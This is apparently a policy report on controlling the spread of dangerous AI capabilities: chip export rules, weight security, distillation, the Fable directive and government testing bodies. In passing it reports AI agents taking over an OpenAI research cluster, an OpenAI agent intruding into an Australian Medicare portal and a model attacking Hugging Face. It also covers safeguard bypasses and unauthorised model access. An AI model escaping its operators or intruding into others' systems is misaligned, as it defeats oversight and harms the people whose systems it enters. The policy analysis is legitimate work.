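BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country and sorted countries into three groups. Companies based in the United States or in 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could receive chips in those countries after signing a one-time certificate. For China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo, officials would refuse licences by default.

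Every other country, including friendly ones such as Poland, India and Brazil, got a quota. The rule measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), a score for computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates 12 million TPP with about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. At that rate, each country's quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027 came to roughly 49,000 chips. The largest AI clusters hold hundreds of thousands. A government could as much as double its quota by giving Washington assurances.

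A company that wanted more could apply for approval as a trusted data centre operator. Its allowance in each country would start at about 40,000 chips and rise to about 320,000 by 2027. In return, it had to cut any ties to the Chinese military, report its chips twice a year and meet detailed security standards, including a ban on windows in the server rooms. American cloud companies could build abroad under a broader approval, but had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any one country outside the allied group.

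The rule also included export controls on model weights, which the law firm Steptoe calls the first ever in *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. These controls applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, nearly five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Companies based outside the allied group would normally be refused the weights.

Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* points out that published weights were exempt. The threshold would also rise with the best published model, so a closed model fell outside the control if training it took less computing than would be needed to match that published model. If a Chinese company published a model as good as Alder, the imaginary model that can attack water plants, Alder's weights would probably no longer be controlled. That makes sense, because guarding something anyone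 can download achieves little, but it meant that foreign developers could narrow an American rule by publishing their models.

An American company could still host its best model and let customers in most of the world send it requests, as long as it did not move the weights. The June 2026 directive instead cut off foreign users of two hosted models.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, arguing that it would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with other countries. BIS did not repeal the text but promised not to enforce it. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren later asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to decide whether the press release announcing this counted as a rule. The original rule was not formally repealed until November 2026,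 in a regulation which noted that it "has never been enforced".

Nobody knows whether the quotas would have worked, but the episode shows how easily a new administration can discard a framework that exists only as a regulation. If the framework had been a statute, the president would have had to persuade Congress to repeal it.

### Chips for China

The administration then loosened the controls on China itself. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the revenue going to the US government. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January by replacing the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review.

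By 11 May, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe. Tencent was to get 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000. The Pentagon now lists both as Chinese military companies. The number of chips approved was about 18 times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed Poland over three years, though the ratio in computing power may differ.

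None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s to China. It still earned $2.4 billion from sales of less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

Other chips reached China without a licence. The best-known case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer. US Commerce Department agents investigated it for months over suspected smuggling, but after Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said his department had followed proper procedure. On 23 November 2026, Commerce added Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian companies to its Entity List, which names foreign firms that Americans may not supply without a licence.

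By then the case had become a scandal over ties between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Huang says he never believed the suspicion, and that Nvidia never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them. But *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, in The Business Times, reports that on 1 December he conceded under oath that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China. Nobody can work out how many from the cases that investigators happen to find.

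A Chinese company could also use the chips without importing any. For years, BIS had advised that renting out computing power was a service outside export controls, so Chinese developers could legally train models on restricted chips in countries such as Malaysia. Under the regulation of November 2026, a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will provide more than 12 million TPP, or about 750 chips, to a company based in China or another embargoed country. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, with an exception for American companies there.

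The threshold applies to one data centre or to several that are linked. A Chinese developer might therefore stay under it by renting 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators, although training a single large model that way would be difficult. The rule also depends on operators finding out who ultimately owns their customers. If a data centre won't supply this information, the exporter is presumed to have known of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

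The remote-access rule may not survive in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier urged Congress to pass a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked the power to act alone. The agency's announcement (BIS, 2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

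### What Congress may add

Congress is close to putting tougher controls into law. Eastland reports that on 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach three measures to the annual defence bill. The bill has not yet passed, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

- **The AI Overwatch Act** would block sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. It also aims to stop Chinese companies from using such chips remotely. Lau and colleagues describe a version with a permanent ban.
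- **The Chip Security Act** would have the Commerce Department require a way of tracking exported chips or checking where they are.
- **The Match Act** covers the machines that make chips. American officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, then impose controls on those countries' companies anyway. ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China.

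Nvidia and other companies had argued that tracking was untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies to install software that can report a chip's location. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) thought governments could already track shipments through manufacturers and distributors, but that location tracking built into the hardware lacked even working prototypes. They also warned that software for monitoring chips may be easier to subvert than hardware.

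China objects to all three measures. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that Beijing called them such a threat in July, when they first headed for the defence bill. Huang objects that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei, its main Chinese rival, a protected market in which to improve its chips. If he is right, controls that slow China for a few years could leave the United States with less influence afterwards. But Huawei would have strong reasons to improve its chips even if Nvidia were selling in China.

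### How much delay chip controls buy

Four years of chip controls have not stopped Chinese companies from building strong models. In AISI's tests, the best Chinese open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones at hacking. The controls may account for all of that gap, or for only part of it if Chinese developers would have trailed American ones anyway because they had less experience or money. Nobody can observe how Chinese developers would have done with free access to chips, so estimates of the controls' effect are guesses.

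Renting and smuggling complicate the comparison further, because a small gap might mean either that chips matter less than people thought or that Chinese companies got plenty of them. In the second case, stricter enforcement could increase the delay. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argues in a book that chip controls can buy time but are not a lasting solution. The record so far is consistent with that view.

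The controls hinder terrorist groups mainly by slowing the companies that publish models. Once the weights are public, many of these models can run on a few chips, and the November threshold of 750 chips was never meant to cover such small quantities.

### Guarding the weights

Keeping model weights private works only as long as nobody steals or leaks them. Spies have no reason to announce a theft, and the victim may never notice it, so the public record probably understates the problem. In December 2026 Wiblin called it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is stealing weights from American companies and has more extensive access to their best models than the US government has. He offered no evidence of an actual theft, but Wildeford and Delaney judged that China very likely could steal a model.

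Leaks by people with permission to use a model are better documented. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model, and within about a week somebody had posted them for anyone to download. A year later, the French company Mistral said an employee at an early customer had leaked a version of one of its models. Neither model was dangerous by today's standards. Both companies had allowed the weights to be stored outside their own machines, which the developers of the strongest closed models mostly avoid.

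Companies could do much more to guard their model weights. Barnett and colleagues rated weight security as needing significant effort before it would work in practice. They rated two backup measures much lower, and neither had a working prototype in 2025. One is a model that runs only on particular hardware, so a stolen copy would be useless elsewhere. The other is a model that nobody can retrain to restore abilities its developer removed.

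Wiblin mentions a more recent hack in which a swarm of AI agents took over an OpenAI research cluster, and complains that the public still hasn't heard the full story. A company that loses control of a cluster to its own software might not hold out long against a foreign intelligence service.

If a government stole Alder's weights, it would probably keep them to itself, so a criminal gang would still have to wait for an open equivalent or a second leak. Good weight security may therefore matter more for competition between states, while even moderate security could keep most criminals out.

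### Who gets through to a hosted model

Distillation gets around weight security because the distiller needs only a model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. These are Anthropic's own figures, and they don't measure how much the exchanges improved the three companies' models. Still, the case shows how hard it is to vet customers on this scale. A company can look for suspicious patterns and close accounts, but the distiller can open new ones.

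Distillation probably shortens the lag without removing it. A student model does best on the kinds of questions its trainers asked the teacher model, and may not match the teacher on long, difficult tasks. A developer could also make distillation less useful by offering its models' most dangerous capabilities only to a small number of vetted customers.

Unauthorised users can gain access to a model even when its developer limits it to a few customers. In April 2026, the month Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to chosen partners, reports emerged that a group of unauthorised users had gained access to it and to other Anthropic models, according to Just Security. Each added partner brings staff and contractors whose accounts somebody might misuse. When Anthropic widened access in June, it helped more defenders but also gave intruders more accounts to target.

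Safeguards on a public model can fail just as quickly, as some of Fable 5's did within two days of its release. Refusals and filters mostly raise the effort an attacker needs, so they stop casual criminals far more often than skilled ones.

One advantage of access controls is that a company can repair them and, as Anthropic did with Fable, switch the model off for everyone in the meantime. No government could do the same with smuggled chips or stolen weights.

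### Open weights across borders

A government can fine a company on its own territory or forbid it to publish, but it has no such authority over a company in another country. Banning a foreign model from domestic servers would affect hospitals and universities that obey the law, but a criminal with a downloaded copy could ignore the ban.

The United States has tried to use its control over chips to regulate model weights abroad. Under the Diffusion Rule, it claimed authority over closed weights that a foreign company had trained abroad, on the ground that the data centre used controlled American technology. In theory that covered much of the world's AI industry. But the rule exempted published weights, so a company needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer but not to release them to everybody. Even without the exemption, American officials could only have punished the developer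 after publication, for instance by cutting off its supply of chips, and the weights would have stayed in circulation.

European law has a similar limit. The AI Act applies to foreign developers that offer their models in the EU, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. The threat of a fine might lead a Chinese company with European customers to change its plans, but it has less effect on a company with no business in Europe.

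Developers in the two leading countries differ in which model weights they publish, more by company choice than by law. The leading American developers keep their strongest models closed and sometimes publish weaker ones, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot, have published the weights of some of their best models. Publishing may suit a company short of chips, since users run the model on their own hardware. If so, chip controls could make open release more attractive to the companies they are meant to slow.

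California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, and New York's, which starts in January 2027, both require disclosure, according to Just Security. Neither lets a regulator stop a release. If an American company decided to publish a model as capable as Mythos, officials would again have to search for a legal power that applied.

If the United States banned the release of models weaker than the best foreign open model, Chinese competitors would supply such models instead. A ban therefore needs either a rising threshold, like the Diffusion Rule's or the one Ball proposed, or an agreement with China.

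### What Washington and Beijing both want

China has its own power stations, banks and hospitals to protect from criminals using models published in China. Its government also sees AI as a risk to the Communist Party's hold on power, so it has another reason to worry about how unknown groups might use the technology. In principle, the two countries therefore share an interest in keeping the most dangerous capabilities from terrorists.

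Their leaders came close to saying so when Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026. According to *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026), the Chinese account of the meeting said the two countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". The American account announced a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, and a communication channel for AI incidents.

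The channel has no means of enforcement or verification. Lonergan compares it with Cold War agreements between Washington and Moscow and sees it as a way to reduce the risk of accidental escalation. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company by mistake, officials could explain before Beijing concluded that it was under attack. That would be very useful, but such a channel is used after something has gone wrong, and denying terrorists a model requires somebody to stop its release beforehand.

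Even the narrower job may be difficult. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Chinese officials refused to take American calls on an existing military hotline. In The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the leadership has agreed on a response, which can take days. An automated cyberattack could be over by then. The article also describes proposals by American and Chinese experts for a dedicated AI hotline and red lines around nuclear command systems. Neither government has publicly endorsed these proposals.

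Since the summit, Washington's most visible steps have been competitive. In November it restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips and blacklisted Megaspeed, and in December congressional leaders cleared the three bills that Beijing opposes. China argues that AI safety must not become a pretext for technological barriers. If Washington asked Beijing to hold back a dangerous open model, Beijing could easily mistake the request for another measure designed to keep China behind.

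A modest agreement might still be possible. Each government could promise to have its own developers' models tested for help with pathogens before anyone published the weights, and to warn the other if a model crossed an agreed threshold. Neither would have to reveal its best models or accept limits on its chips. Chinese companies publish more of their strongest models, so China would be giving up more and would probably want something in return.

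### How long each control lasts

The ranking below estimates how long each control delays criminals and terrorists from getting a dangerous capability. Only the figure of 4 to 7 months comes from measurement, and it covers only hacking. The rest are rough judgements. The delays overlap, so adding them would exaggerate the total.

| Rank | Control | Plausible delay today | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
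| 1 | Keeping the strongest weights private and secure | 4 to 7 months | A theft could reduce the delay to nothing for a foreign government, and a later leak could do so for everyone |
| 2 | Controls on chips | From almost nothing to several months | Nobody knows how fast Chinese developers would have moved without them, or how many chips they obtained anyway |
| 3 | Vetting and safeguards on hosted models | Days for a skilled attacker, months for a casual one | New bypasses appear unpredictably, though companies can repair them |
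| 4 | One country's limits on open release | Close to nothing if an equal model is available abroad | The delay could be much longer if every major producer took part |

Keeping weights private comes first because the other controls depend on it. If Alder's developer published its weights tomorrow, chip controls would do little to stop a gang from running the model, and the developer's filters would protect nobody. Chip controls come second because they may cause much of the delay before an open equivalent appears. They would rank higher in a contest between governments, since a state building its own frontier models needs far more chips than a gang does.

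Limits on open release rank last because a single government can't impose them on the rest of the world. Barnett and colleagues found no technological obstacle to these limits, whereas they thought weight security still needed a lot of work.

If China and the United States both kept models like Alder closed, the delay could last until other groups could afford to train their own. On the invented figures used earlier for Alder's falling training cost, that might take three to five years. Real costs could fall faster or more slowly, but even three years would be several times the present lag.

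## Whether preparation makes government responses better

A delay of 4 to 7 months helps only if a government uses it well. The arguments of Leicht and Phillips-Robins imply that an unprepared government will use it badly, while those of Sacks and others who would wait for evidence imply that its officials will cope once they can see what a model does.

| | Supporters of preparation expect it to | Supporters of waiting expect it to |
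|---|---|---|
| Severity | Overreact, because a ban is the only tool ready | Correct its mistakes quickly, while a bad standing rule would last for years |
| Evidence | Act on whatever reaches it first | Know more than any forecaster, because the model exists |
| Legal powers | Stretch an old law | Manage with existing law |
| Timing | Learn of dangers late | Hear early from companies that trust it |
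| Options | Sometimes have none left | Rely on companies and defenders to fill gaps |

Leicht and Phillips-Robins wrote after the June directive and based part of their argument on it, so the directive is more an illustration of their predictions than a test of them. Events in the months after June are a fairer test.

### A broad order that lasted 18 days

Lutnick's letter cited a narrow danger, use by foreign military intelligence, but imposed a licence requirement that covered every foreign person. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein pointed out that a control on foreign employees could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

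The order also took the models away from people using them for defence. Axios reported that this weakened allied countries' cyber capabilities. According to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, a security researcher who had seen the findings behind the alarm thought they came from "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI".

Whether this was an overreaction depends on what makes a model dangerous. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, describes two tests. Officials could ask how much a model adds to what an adversary can already get elsewhere, which is how Anthropic defended Fable, or only whether the model has a sensitive ability. Hoefer expects officials to drift towards the second test because it takes less knowledge to apply.

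The directive doesn't fit either test well. By Anthropic's account, Fable added little to what GPT-5.5 could do. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on comparable models. One report, based on a single source, claimed that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. If that were true, a ban on foreigners would make more sense, but Anthropic says officials never raised it.

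Supporters of waiting can fairly reply that the mistake, if it was one, lasted 18 days, and that standing rules can stay wrong for much longer. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran American export controls, includes communications satellites in a list of technologies for which strict controls encouraged buyers to look elsewhere. In 1998, after a scandal over American help for Chinese rockets, Congress put these satellites under the same export rules as weapons. It didn't let officials relax the rules for 14 years, while European manufacturers advertised satellites free of American parts.

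The satellite law suggests that governments do the most damage when they improvise a measure and then make it permanent. Because the law was a hurried reaction, it isn't simply evidence against preparation.

### Tests that did not decide anything

Supporters of preparation want the government to employ people who can test models, and in June it already did. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article on the AI policy news site Transformer. But its results apparently had little influence on the decision. The article describes a contest among people with access to the president, including Bessent, Wiles, Sacks and several business leaders.

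Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, gave Congress a different account. He testified that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, S&P Global reported. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

Both accounts could be partly true. Officials may have had CAISI's assessment but relied mainly on Jassy's warning and the NSA's review. Nobody outside the government can check, because the government hasn't published the assessment.

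Hoefer thinks what is missing is a published standard specifying which findings lead to which restrictions. Under such a standard, a bypass might have justified a recall only if it let a novice do something that no other public model allowed. CAISI could then have compared Fable with GPT-5.5, and officials would have had to take the result into account. More testers alone would probably not have changed what happened in June.

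### Whether using a model is an export

The prediction about doubtful legal powers has held up best. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence and takes effect at once, without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the department had often used these letters to control sales of chipmaking equipment and semiconductors to China. But Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes applying export controls to AI models and to access to them as unprecedented.

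According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the letter relied on two provisions. One covers exports that may go to military intelligence users in a fixed list of countries. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Even if both provisions cover Fable, the department still has to show that a customer who uses Fable receives an export.

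Suppose an engineer in Munich types a question into Fable, and the model answers her from a server in the United States. If Anthropic sent her the model's weights, that would almost certainly be an export. But the weights stay on the server, and it is much less clear that sending her an answer counts as an export.

If she asks the same question while visiting California, the rules apply only if someone "releases" technology or source code to her. In 2016 the department explained that potential access to a technology isn't a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. It had also treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

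The department's best argument may be that access to a model allows distillation. In response, the Harvard Law Review essay draws a comparison with ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run a version called object code, which people mostly can't. Giving a foreigner in the United States source code can count as an export, but giving her object code does not, even though an expert could laboriously work backwards from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make a model's answer an export.

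Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and calls its legal framework at least plausible. The rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that explained how to build a controlled hacking tool might itself be controlled. But this theory would cover only particular answers, and the letter covered all use of both models. To justify the wider ban, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers, which was the point in dispute. Rozenshtein also notes that in January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote use of American technology. Its members evidently doubted that existing law already covered such use.

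The courts may never settle the question for Fable. Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company, asked a judge to cancel the directive, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business (The Next Web, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which probably left the judge with little to decide. But Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

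A better-prepared government could have had a statute that defined access, set a standard and gave the company a quick hearing. The administration had opposed such rules. Without them, the department may have had no tool except one-off private letters, according to Just Security. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would not have helped, because it mostly did not regulate hosted models.

### CAISI after the alarm

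The American office that tests models does not appear to have come out of the summer stronger, which counts against the idea that governments learn from a shock. In November the office, by then called CAISSI, had $10 million a year, no permanent head and no recent public research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

The office had problems before the directive. In April the White House removed a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of the parent institute has since done both jobs. In June officials including Cairncross told the office to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the new executive order (Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal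 report). The agencies finished designing the review by 1 August, but three months later the office still wasn't publishing.

In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the US AI testing agency to the White House. An official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Some critics fear that staff so close to the president will soften their findings, while others think the move could bring the agency more attention and money.

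The testing office received $10 million for the third year in a row, and the bill to put it into law would provide $20 million. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the office will eventually need about $100 million. The bureau that sent the June letter asked Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, an increase almost 18 times the testing office's annual budget.

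Officials built the clearinghouse for software flaws after Mythos, but the office most likely to notice a different kind of danger got no extra money. Leicht and Phillips-Robins also predicted that leaders would turn to the intelligence agencies, and in October Trump put the director of national intelligence in charge of AI. The appointment supports their prediction, but less strongly because the June executive order had already given the NSA the main decision about models.

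### Repairs without a government plan

The best evidence for improvisation is Project Glasswing. Anthropic committed $100 million to help its partners fix the flaws that Mythos Preview could exploit, according to Just Security, and no official had to order it. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, calls the effort an "ad hoc success" that worked only because one company chose to act responsibly.

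Anthropic improvised the list of partners, but it could draw on a lot of older preparation, including the methods those partners used. Software makers already employed security teams and could send updates to millions of machines. Researchers customarily kept a flaw secret while the software's maker repaired it. Since 1999, a public catalogue funded by the American government has given known flaws standard numbers so that everyone can tell which one a patch repairs.

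Nobody can count the attacks that Glasswing prevented, but it suggests that a government can leave much of the defensive work to industry where that industry is large and well practised. Biology has no equivalent, since a health ministry can't protect a population the way a software company protects its users, by sending out an update.

A biological danger would also be harder to recognise. SecureBio explains that a model can carry out a whole cyberattack inside a computer, where testers can watch it, but to cause harm with a pathogen, someone has to obtain materials and succeed at laboratory work. A model's help with these steps would probably increase gradually, so officials could spend months arguing about whether it had become dangerous. The difference between cyber and biological risks is real, although SecureBio develops tests for biological risk and so has an interest in governments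 wanting more of them.

### What Britain's testers could and could not do

Britain has had a standing body to test frontier models, the AI Security Institute, since November 2023. Transformer puts its funding at almost six times that of its American counterpart, CAISI, which has about $15 million this year including a technology loan. The Associated Press leaves out the loan and puts the ratio at about eight to one. Both ratios imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

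The money seems to have paid for expertise that developers use. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and that Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. AISI also works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. AISI could measure the shrinking lag between open and closed models only because it had run similar tests in 2025.

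This preparation gave Britain knowledge but little control. AISI has no power to stop a release. Its tests of Fable did not prevent the bypass that Amazon found, and British users lost the model along with everyone else. AISI also depends on companies for access to their models, which the unpublished American framework might restrict.

### European powers that arrived in August

The European Union has the legal powers that Britain lacks. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, order a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

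European legislators had prepared for such a model by agreeing on these powers in 2024, but the Commission couldn't yet use them when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April or released Fable in June.

The Commission does not appear to have publicly fined a developer or restricted a model in the first four months. Developers may be complying, the Commission's staff may still be gathering information, or officials may hesitate to punish American companies. A case like Fable would be difficult for them too, because neither the AI Act nor its compliance guidance specifies how much a company must reduce a risk or how to measure the reduction, as Just Security pointed out in the spring. European officials have a much clearer legal basis than Lutnick had, but they would still have to decide for themselves when a weakness was serious enough to act on.

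The Commission can take a model off the European market, but it can't keep one there when the US government cuts off access.

### Learning three months late

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent intruded into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and Australia did not learn of it until September. This was more a failure of warning than a case of proliferation, but a government that learns of a dangerous capability three months late has lost much of the time it had to respond.

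Australia had made some preparations. In November 2025 it announced an AI safety institute, due to open early the next year, and in December it decided to rely mainly on existing laws. One of those laws requires operators of critical infrastructure to report the most serious cyber incidents within 12 hours of becoming aware of them, so the deadline doesn't apply to incidents they haven't noticed. When an AI agent breaks into a system, the developer's logs may hold the clearest record of what happened, but a foreign developer may have no duty to report it. A good testing institute would not have solved this problem, but a rule requiring developers to notify any government whose systems their agents enter might have.

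American legislators were in a similar position in July, when OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Companies can have legal as well as commercial reasons to keep quiet. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Rebecca Hersman (2026), a former Pentagon official, explains that export-control law can make it an offence to pass on findings that would help someone build a weapon, so a developer that discovers something alarming may be safer saying nothing. She calls the June response a "pickup game" in which government and industry made up the rules as they went. She proposes a permanent centre where officials and developers with security clearances could share such findings, beginning with biology. Regulators and the police could not punish companies based on what they told the centre. That promise would make early warnings more likely,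 and the government could not credibly make it for the first time during a crisis.

### What became of the AI Action Plan

The United States had a written plan for responding to AI incidents before Mythos. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that CAISI's parent institute work with industry to give response teams standards and equipment for such incidents. It also called for CISA to revise its cyber incident playbooks to cover AI systems, and for agencies' security chiefs to consult CAISI.

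Little of this was visible in June. The officials who questioned Amodei followed no known playbook, and the office they were supposed to consult had little influence. Revised playbooks might not have helped much, because the passage was mainly about AI systems failing inside important services. Officials feared what an attacker might do with Fable, which had not failed in that way, and the plan had no procedure for deciding whether to withdraw a model from sale.

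The plan's biosecurity passage was more specific. It would require institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screened orders and verified customers, and the government would enforce this instead of relying on voluntary statements. The plan would also give suppliers a way to share data about suspicious customers.

Officials slowly carried out at least part of this. In May 2025 Trump gave them 90 days to revise or replace the earlier screening rules. A national screening policy was in place by 26 November 2026, more than 15 months after that deadline, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI #196*. It will take longer to establish how closely suppliers follow the policy.

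Officials can also ignore a plan they have just made. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* describes how the administration "reached past" its own ten-day-old executive order in June and used its export-control powers instead. Agencies still had seven weeks to design the order's review, so officials had no working procedure to follow, but the order would not have required them to follow one.

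### Nuclear controls and the timing of shocks

Agencies designed the model review in two months, while the DNA rules took well over a year, probably in part because Mythos had frightened senior officials and no AI-assisted biological attack had done so. Supporters of waiting can point to the same pattern in nuclear history, where governments created several controls after shocks, including the Nuclear Suppliers Group. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq discovered that the country had been running a secret weapons programme while a member of the nonproliferation treaty. In 1997 the IAEA approved a model agreement that gave its inspectors wider access.

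The response to Chernobyl was much faster. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union announced the accident only after instruments in Sweden had detected the radiation two days later. By the end of September, governments had adopted a treaty that requires countries to give early notice of such accidents. The negotiators could start from nonbinding guidelines that the IAEA had published in 1985 on what to report and how to exchange information.

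Chernobyl made governments willing to accept a duty they had avoided, and the guidelines gave them a sensible text to work from. That supports a modest form of preparation, in which officials write and test rules before they can persuade anyone to adopt them. In June 2026 American officials had no such draft for recalling a model, so they adapted a letter designed to control physical exports.

Relying on shocks to prompt governments to create controls would be risky. Most nuclear shocks were discoveries, tests or accidents that left governments time to respond. But governments might not have convincing evidence that an AI model can help someone start a pandemic until someone has used one to do it.

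### Politics, personal conflict and very few cases

What happened in 2026 may reflect hostility toward Anthropic as well as poor preparation. The administration was already in a bitter dispute with the company before the directive. Afterward, Rozenshtein reports, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated having "kicked [Anthropic] out of our building". Transformer attributes the removal of CAISI's director in April partly to the same hostility. Even with excellent tests, an equally hostile government might have treated the company just as harshly.

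That month, the administration threatened Anthropic with criminal penalties but asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, although it had the same staff and tests in both cases. Lack of capacity therefore can't explain the difference. Personal conflict might, but so might OpenAI's willingness to cooperate, or the fact that Fable was already on sale when the alarm was raised.

Politics also helps explain why the government was unprepared. The Wall Street Journal described a struggle over who would control model testing. Some officials thought the executive order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing. CAISI's weakness was therefore partly a choice, and a plan that only called for a stronger testing office would have met the same resistance. A statute might have protected the office better, because the White House could not have changed its duties so easily.

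One recalled model and one delayed launch are too few cases to show how often unprepared governments overreact. Britain, the European Union and Australia add only limited evidence, because they differ from the United States in many ways besides preparation and none of them had to decide within hours whether to withdraw a leading model made by one of its own companies. The prediction that governments will run out of options is also untested. Anthropic and OpenAI kept control of their models' weights, so officials could still restrict the models, and the strongest new open model, Kimi K3, was much weaker at hacking than the leading American models.

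A better test would come if a government with capable testers, a clear statute and a published threshold received a warning like Jassy's. No government has yet been in that position. The United States may come closest when the next alarming model goes through the framework that agencies completed in August. But outsiders will learn little if the threshold, the test results and the reasons for the decision all stay secret.
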